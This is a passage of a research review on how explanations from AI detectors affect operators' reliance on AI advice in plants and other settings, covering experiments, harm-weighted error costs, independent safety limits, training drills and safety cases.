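The last misunderstanding is the most worrying, because an operator who believes that the AI is already correcting a problem may wait for it to do so. Operators can misread even a faithful attribution this way, and asking them to rate its helpfulness would not reveal the mistake. The matrix was still of some use, because it led operators to look at the highly ranked sensors first. The exercise needs only a screen and a few operators, so it is worth doing before any larger trial.

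### Heatmaps in a factory and a hospital task

The strongest evidence that explanations can improve decisions comes from a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 experienced workers to each approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photographs. Every worker saw an AI quality score for each board, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the AI had detected possible defects. The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

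Only 28 of the 200 boards were defective, so a worker who approved everything would have been right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected, so approving everything scores 50%.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
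| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory experiment, workers who saw heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones than workers who saw only its score. They took no longer, at about five seconds per board. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only the score did worse than that, while 73.1% of those with heatmaps did better.

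Radiologists also became more accurate with heatmaps, but they overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions. All of the gain came from healthy X-rays. The averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of these without heatmaps and 77% with them, while the share of lesions they found did not change. Senoner and colleagues conclude that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, but this was true only in the factory.

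The overruling figures are based on few AI errors. The AI's published scores imply that it made five wrong predictions on the 200 boards and five on the 50 X-rays. The average factory worker thus overruled 4.8 of the five wrong predictions with heatmaps and 4.3 without, a statistically significant difference. The average radiologist overruled 2.5 with heatmaps and 2.9 without. The paper gives no significance test for this difference, so it may be due to chance. All participants in each experiment also saw the same five errors, and a different five might have been easier or harder to spot.

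The difference probably arose because the factory workers could check the heatmap more easily. They had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, so they could look at the marked spot and see whether a component was missing. A faint shadow on a lung is harder to judge by looking again. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that lists of important features rarely help people and AI together outperform either alone, and looks for the reason in whether people can verify the advice. The researchers who ran the board inspection also repeated it with untrained online workers, whose balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points. Since these workers had no experience of the boards, much of the benefit probably came from knowing where to look.

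The closest equivalent in a control room is a ranking of sensors, which is harder to check because a plant's trend lines may show only a defect's effects on other equipment, while a photograph of a board usually shows the defect itself. An operator could check the explanation more as the factory worker can if they could see the expected curve beside the actual one or ask a colleague to read a gauge on the tank.

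Participants in both experiments made no judgment before seeing the AI's, so the reliance ratios cannot be computed. A worker who rejected a board that the AI had approved might have rejected it without any AI. Senoner and colleagues also point out that they studied one type of task with one type of explanation, and that defects were more common than in normal work. People who expect a defect in one board out of seven probably look more carefully than an operator who has seen no real fault for a month.

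### When explanations make all advice more convincing

In other experiments, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in the study that defined the reliance ratios, explanations affected how people used right advice but had no significant effect on how often they resisted wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed features, but lowered RSR by between 1% and 25% compared with no explanation.

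In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper states that the gain in appropriate reliance is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

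In the clearest example of this pattern, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, gave 306 online participants ten loan applications and an AI that was right about seven of them. Participants decided, saw the AI's advice, and decided again. One group got no explanation. Others could consult a dashboard with five explanation methods, a scripted chatbot, or a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4. The results for three of the groups were as follows:

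| | No explanation | Dashboard | Language-model chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgments that agreed with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| RAIR (mistakes corrected by right advice) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR (right judgments kept against wrong advice) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups, but RSR fell steeply. Each person received only three wrong pieces of advice, so an individual's RSR may depend on a single loan and be either 0 or 1, which makes the group averages rough. As a check, the agreement and accuracy figures together imply that people rejected about 30% of the wrong advice without explanations, 15% with the dashboard and 7% with the language model. The same groups followed about 76%, 86% and 87% of the right advice, respectively.

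The effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If $q$ is the share of advice that is right, and an explanation raises the rate of following right advice by $\Delta_r$ and wrong advice by $\Delta_w$, then for yes-or-no decisions

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = q\,\Delta_r - (1-q)\,\Delta_w$$

For the language model, $q$ was 0.7, $\Delta_r$ about 0.11 and $\Delta_w$ about 0.23, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have dropped by about six percentage points. Many plant detectors produce more false alarms than true ones, so an experiment with a mostly correct AI can make an explanation look more helpful than it would be in a plant.

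Participants with any of the first three explanation interfaces (the dashboard, the scripted chatbot or a version that drew on their own criteria) rated the AI as easier to understand and predict than those without one. A more objective test compared the three features each participant thought most important with the SHAP ranking, and the language-model group did significantly worse on it than the other groups with explanations. That group also spent the longest on the study, 62 minutes on average, so haste doesn't explain the result. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju suggest an illusion of understanding, in which a fluent answer makes people think they understand more than they do. Higher ratings of understanding, usefulness and trust correlated with more over-reliance. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might report the evidence more accurately, but it would probably be at least as persuasive.

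### The drone study and its figures

One recent experiment seems to confirm this for cyber-physical systems. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) describe a trial in which 57 people judged the same 20 alerts about attacks on drones. The detector was wrong about six of the alerts. Nineteen participants received no explanation, 19 used a dashboard, and 19 used a chatbot based on the language model Llama 3.1.

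The design has two good features. The chatbot and the dashboard drew on the same explanations, so the study compared how people received them. The researchers also included some alerts that the detector got wrong with high confidence and others that it got right with low confidence, so participants could not simply trust the confidence score.

According to the paper, accuracy rose from 0.62 without explanations to 0.74 with the dashboard and 0.71 with the chatbot. RSR fell from 0.57 without explanations to 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 vs. 3.90).

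However, these reliance figures are the same as those in the loan study. All 12 averages for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR match to two decimal places, and so do all 15 standard deviations, including those for accuracy. The five test statistics also match, although the loan study's come from 306 people in five groups and the drone study had 57 people in three. Two experiments with different people and tasks would not produce such a match by chance. Nguyen and colleagues neither cite the loan study nor explain the resemblance.

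The drone study's comparison differs from the loan study's only in the two accuracies, which are 0.74 and 0.71 instead of 0.65 and 0.63. But the test statistic for accuracy is still 9.09, and it should have changed when the averages did. Unless the researchers publish data that explain the match, the drone study can't count as independent evidence that explanations raise accuracy or weaken self-reliance. The loan study still supports the finding about self-reliance, but not the gain in accuracy.

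The experiment would have limits even if its figures were sound. It used only six wrong alerts, and RSR counts only those that a participant had judged correctly at first. Each group of 19 people made at most 114 such judgments, all about the same six alerts, so one confusing alert could noticeably shift the result. The participants had experience with AI or machine learning, but the paper doesn't describe them as working drone operators. They may be better than operators at reading a SHAP chart but worse at recognizing an implausible flight path. They also reviewed past incidents, without the distraction of a drone in flight.

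### Trials with working operators

Most research on reliance has this last problem. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices, and that seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Studies with professionals, such as the air traffic controllers who watched Project Bluebird's agents, have mostly recorded opinions and comments rather than decisions with a known right answer.

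The Siemens experiment shows that a better trial is feasible. It used the staff of one shift, took each worker at most 35 minutes, and ran on a copy of the normal inspection software. A water utility could run a similar trial on its training simulator. Operators would respond to recorded alarms, including false ones in their usual proportion, and a randomly chosen half of the operators would see explanations.

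The trial should include true alarms with wrong explanations, the case that worried the security engineer Mink and colleagues interviewed. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have begun to extend the reliance ratios to such cases. The trial should also record which component the operator chose to inspect and how long the choice took. If operators were asked only whether the alarm was real, one who accepted it but inspected the wrong pump would count as a success.

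## When greater trust makes operation less safe

Operators who trust an AI tool more will follow more of its advice, including more of its wrong advice unless the explanations also make mistakes easier to notice. Distrust also carries a risk, because an operator may switch the tool off, and then it can't prevent any accidents.

As a detector's AI improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but operators may catch a smaller share of them. In research on automation, complacency means monitoring a system too little to catch its failures. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable, and people who trust a system more tend to monitor it less effectively.

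### Weighing errors by harm

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. An operator can err by rejecting right advice or by following wrong advice. The rates in this example are fictional:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 7% of 980 = 68.6 | 1% of 980 = 9.8 |
| Wrong advice followed | 43% of 20 = 8.6 | 89% of 20 = 17.8 |
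| Total errors | 77.2 | 27.6 |
| Total cost, if following wrong advice costs 10 and a needless rejection costs 1 | 154.6 | 187.8 |

Explanations reduce the number of errors from about 77 to 28, but when following wrong advice is weighted ten times as heavily as rejecting correct advice, the weighted total rises from about 155 to 188. An experiment that measured only accuracy would therefore make the explanations look like a clear success.

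To find the break-even point, let $w$ be the share of advice that is wrong, $r$ the rate at which operators reject right advice, $f$ the rate at which they follow wrong advice, and $k$ the cost of following wrong advice relative to a needless rejection. The average cost per recommendation is $(1-w)\,r + k\,w f$. With the subscript 0 for no explanations and 1 for explanations, the explanations lower the cost only if

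$$k < \frac{(1-w)(r_0-r_1)}{w\,(f_1-f_0)} = \frac{0.98 \times 0.06}{0.02 \times 0.46} \approx 6.4$$

An engineer can use this result without knowing the exact value of $k$. If rejecting correct advice leads to a short inspection and following wrong advice could flood a pump hall, $k$ is far above 6.4, and these explanations make the plant less safe.

The break-even point depends heavily on how researchers measure $f$. The 43% and 89% match how often people in the loan study abandoned a correct first judgment when the advice was wrong, without explanations and with the language-model chatbot respectively. If cases where their first judgment was also wrong are included, people followed about 70% and 93% of the wrong advice, which would raise the break-even ratio to about 13.

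Harm weighting can also change the conclusions drawn from real experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. The fuller display cut needless rejections from 24.2% to 17.0% of all decisions, but people followed wrong advice in 16.1% of decisions instead of 14.1%. The fuller display is better only if following wrong advice does less than about three and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection. This ratio is rough because the two-point rise could be due to chance.

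Some wrong predictions also do more harm than others. The published scores in the radiology experiment by Senoner and colleagues imply that two of the AI's five wrong predictions were missed lesions and three were false warnings. The researchers point out that missing a lesion is more serious than sending a healthy patient for another scan. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer wrong predictions but found the same share of lesions, so their extra errors may have led only to unnecessary scans. A plant's evaluators should likewise give separate weights to dismissing a real overflow alarm and shutting down the supply over a false one.

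Weighting by harm makes trials harder because the rarest cases get the most weight. If $k$ is 100, a rise of five percentage points in $f$ adds only one error per 1,000 recommendations, but that error outweighs the 59 needless rejections that the explanations prevent. To detect a rise from 43% to 48% with the usual 80% statistical power, a trial would need about 1,550 judgments of wrong advice in each group. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, as in normal operation, that means about 78,000 recommendations per group. Researchers therefore have to add wrong advice and scale the results back to its real frequency. The scaled results may be too favorable, since people who see many mistakes probably become more careful.

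### Explanations as a condition of use

Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, argue that operators won't adopt an AI they can't understand. They draw on two projects that use AI to control heating, ventilation and lighting. Facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort, so they must be able to override the AI and explain its failures to tenants or regulators. After a mistake such as flickering lights, operators often disable the system and may still distrust it after the repair. Fettke, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *XABPs*, similarly argue that when nobody can explain a failure in an automated business process, it is hard to assign responsibility or correct the cause.

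If this is right, the worked example makes the wrong comparison, because operators who would switch off an unexplained tool would then work unaided. Suppose that in the same 1,000 situations, they would make 25 mistakes as serious as following wrong advice. The total harm would be 250, compared with 188 for the explained tool, so the explained tool would be safer. A trial should therefore include a group without any AI.

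The evidence that operators disable unexplained systems comes from project experience, which Zech and colleagues say still needs validation. Explanations also don't always increase use. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations, and several linked them to being more willing to act on the AI's advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how much advice participants accepted or how confident they were.

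The argument is weaker for oversight, because an explanation may well keep a tool in use without helping anyone supervise it. Eye tracking in the nurse-scheduling study suggested that participants read the explanation instead of checking the shift plan, which was the basis for their decision. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which those who received explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including the incorrect ones.

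### Evidence the operator can check

Others hold that an explanation improves decisions only when it points to evidence the user can check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which explanations kept people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. This would explain the good results with heatmaps in the Siemens factory.

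Persuasive text can do harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when a language model explained its predictions. Much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* compared a chatbot with a dashboard in a study of 134 industrial decision-makers. The chatbot reduced their mental workload and saved time on easier tasks, but these advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex, and neither tool consistently led to more accurate decisions. The paper recommends combining conversation with a graphical overview and evidence that people can verify.

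But people can see the evidence that a diagnosis is false and still follow it. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 23 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and proposed repairs. The students could check each diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes. Every diagnosis was right except the last, and 74% of the students followed that one and ordered the wrong repair. Most of them had checked only part of the evidence, but one in five had looked at everything needed to prove the diagnosis wrong.

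The students were new to the system, and experienced operators might have interpreted the readings better. Still, the result suggests that a link to the raw data does not necessarily make an explanation safe. Evaluators should measure how long it takes to check the data and how often checking changes a wrong answer.

The check also has to provide new information. In the used-car experiment, people followed the AI more when its verdicts on the photograph and the specifications agreed, although the AI was no more accurate in those cases. An operator could make the same mistake by treating two indicators as independent when both depend on one falsified reading.

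### Limits that work without the explanation

An explanation can prevent harm only if a person acts on it, and that person may be busy or may believe a wrong explanation. A float switch that cuts power to the inflow pump when the water gets too high works whether or not the operator trusts the AI. Zech and colleagues say dangerous failures are rare in buildings because of such protections and because buildings heat and cool slowly. They want engineers to check every control action against physical constraints and safety bounds. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly ask for failsafes that return the process to conventional automation or manual control.

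Limits can also change whether explanations help. Suppose that in the worked example limits prevent nine tenths of the harm from following wrong advice. The relative cost $k$ falls from 10 to 1, and the totals become 77 without explanations and 28 with them. Explanations that make operators more trusting are therefore less risky in a plant with good limits.

Results on restoring power grids support the use of limits, though experiments on trust don't test them. A power-flow check stopped more than 15,000 unsafe proposals from language models, no matter how good the arguments for them were.

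A limit must be independent of whatever it guards against. If an attacker freezes a tank's level reading, an interlock that uses the same sensor won't trip. Limits also cover only the dangers someone foresaw. A wrong diagnosis that sends a technician to the wrong pump crosses no limit, and equipment can wear out while every reading stays within bounds. After a limit stops the process, someone still has to find the cause before restarting it.

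The evidence best supports using limits to prevent severe, foreseeable harm, and using checkable explanations for diagnosis, which limits can't provide. Encouraging adoption is a good reason to offer an explanation, but not a reason to count it as a safeguard.

### Asking for the operator's judgment first

Withholding the AI's advice until the operator has made a judgment can reduce over-reliance. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and the rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. It reports that forcing people to consider why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that people often found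 the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

Raees and Papangelis's review also classes cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive effect, but it doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, most clearly among people with little inclination toward effortful thinking.

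If a first judgment takes ten seconds, an operator at Northumbrian Water would spend seven and a half minutes of each hour making them at the usual rate of 45 alarms an hour, and 33 minutes at the peak of 200. It makes more sense to require a first judgment only for actions that are hard to undo, such as bypassing a safety device.

### Showing uncertainty

A confidence figure is quick to read, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) measured how much more often people followed right advice than wrong advice. Showing the AI's confidence increased this difference significantly, while written explanations did not. But Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty among the methods that had no effect, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found both positive and negative effects of explanations and uncertainty displays. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that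 phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." can reduce over-reliance, depending on how the AI expresses the doubt.

A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten recommendations marked 90% certain are right. The figures may become inaccurate when sensors drift or an attack pushes the plant into conditions outside the model's training data, which is also when operators most need to be warned that a recommendation may be wrong. Evaluators should therefore check the figures separately on drifted data and on recorded attacks.

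### Training on wrong advice

Bahner and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test training. All the students heard that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during training, when it missed two of ten faults. In the later test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice the first missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. For the second missed fault, the rates were 22% and 18%, so the first group seems to have learned nearly as much from one real failure as it would have from the training.

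The training did not help with the false diagnosis, which both groups followed about equally often. In an earlier experiment by the same team, by contrast, practice with false diagnoses made people check later diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely for missed alarms. Operators therefore need practice with each way the AI can fail, presumably including correct alarms with wrong explanations.

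Even then, training only partly helps. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces the bias to technical design and organizations as well as individual users, so a plant that rewards operators for clearing alarms quickly may undo the benefits of training.

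*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular exercises that test whether staff recognize mistakes in AI advice. A plant should run them on a simulator, where an uncaught mistake does no damage. Drills take staff away from their normal work but don't add to the time spent on each alarm. They would also produce up-to-date estimates of $f$ for the plant's own operators, which no published experiment can provide.

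### Showing less under time pressure

Time pressure affects how people use advice, though not always in the same way. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 people assessed pathology images with AI help, and their average reliance on the advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 when time was short. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, time pressure made people who were shown LIME explanations worse at both correcting their own mistakes and resisting the AI's.

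Neither experiment tested shorter explanations, so the case for withholding detail is indirect. Shorter explanations take less time to read and leave operators more attention for the process. However, an explanation that gives only a verdict leaves the operator nothing to check. A better short version would name the suspect component and show its expected and actual readings, with the full explanation available later. Evaluators should test this version against the full one at realistic alarm rates.

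### Misled and revealing explanations

Someone who can manipulate an AI's data or software may also be able to manipulate its explanations. An explanation computed from falsified readings may point to the wrong cause and will look no different from a correct one, so a normal-looking explanation is not evidence that the data are genuine.

Explanations can also reveal which of a plant's sensors matter, how its components are connected and what counts as normal. CISA and ASD's ACSC treat logic diagrams and safety-related information as highly valuable to attackers, and warn that process measurements can give insight into an organization's activities. Owners should control access to stored explanations as strictly as access to engineering documents.

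### What an explanation can support in a safety case

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) names its four components as objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains that test results also need an argument for how they establish that no unreasonable risk remains. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides patterns for such arguments and a process for producing the evidence.

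Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, conclude that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves. One difficulty is that the explanation itself needs evidence that it is correct. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says that explanations could give a certification authority confidence and help people operate the system, but that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking. Deletion tests and recorded attacks now supply part of that evidence.

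How much an explanation contributes depends on the claim:

| Claim in the safety case | What explanations contribute | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The detector doesn't rely on irrelevant signals | Faithful explanations can expose such reliance, but can't rule it out in untested situations | Tests on drifted data and in every operating mode |
| Operators can find the faulty component in time | A ranking that has been accurate on known causes | Timed trials with operators |
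| Operators will overrule wrong advice | Nothing by their mere presence | Trials and drills that include wrong advice |
| Wrong advice can't make the tank overflow | Nothing | An independent high-level switch and its test record |
| Investigators can reconstruct a decision | The stored original explanation | Logged inputs, outputs and model version |

A rough calculation for the worked example shows that the independence of the switch matters far more than the explanations do. Suppose that the AI makes its 1,000 recommendations in a year, that one in ten of the wrong ones that operators follow would make a tank overflow, and that an independent switch fails to prevent this one time in 1,000. An overflow would then occur about once in 1,200 years without explanations and once in 560 years with them. If the wrong advice comes from a falsified level reading and the switch uses the same sensor,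 the switch gives no protection, and the intervals shrink to about 14 months without explanations and 7 months with them.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making explainability a core safety function and including it in the safety cases and hazard logs of England's health service. Recording explanations there is sensible, because it gives someone the job of checking them. But a plant should claim that explanations reduce risk only if a trial with its operators has shown that they do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes the criticism that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, and a convincing explanation could easily add to that.

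The safety case should state which model version, explanation method, display and group of operators the trial covered. If engineers retrain the detector or replace the dashboard with a chatbot, the old trial no longer shows how often operators will follow wrong advice, so the plant has to measure this again.
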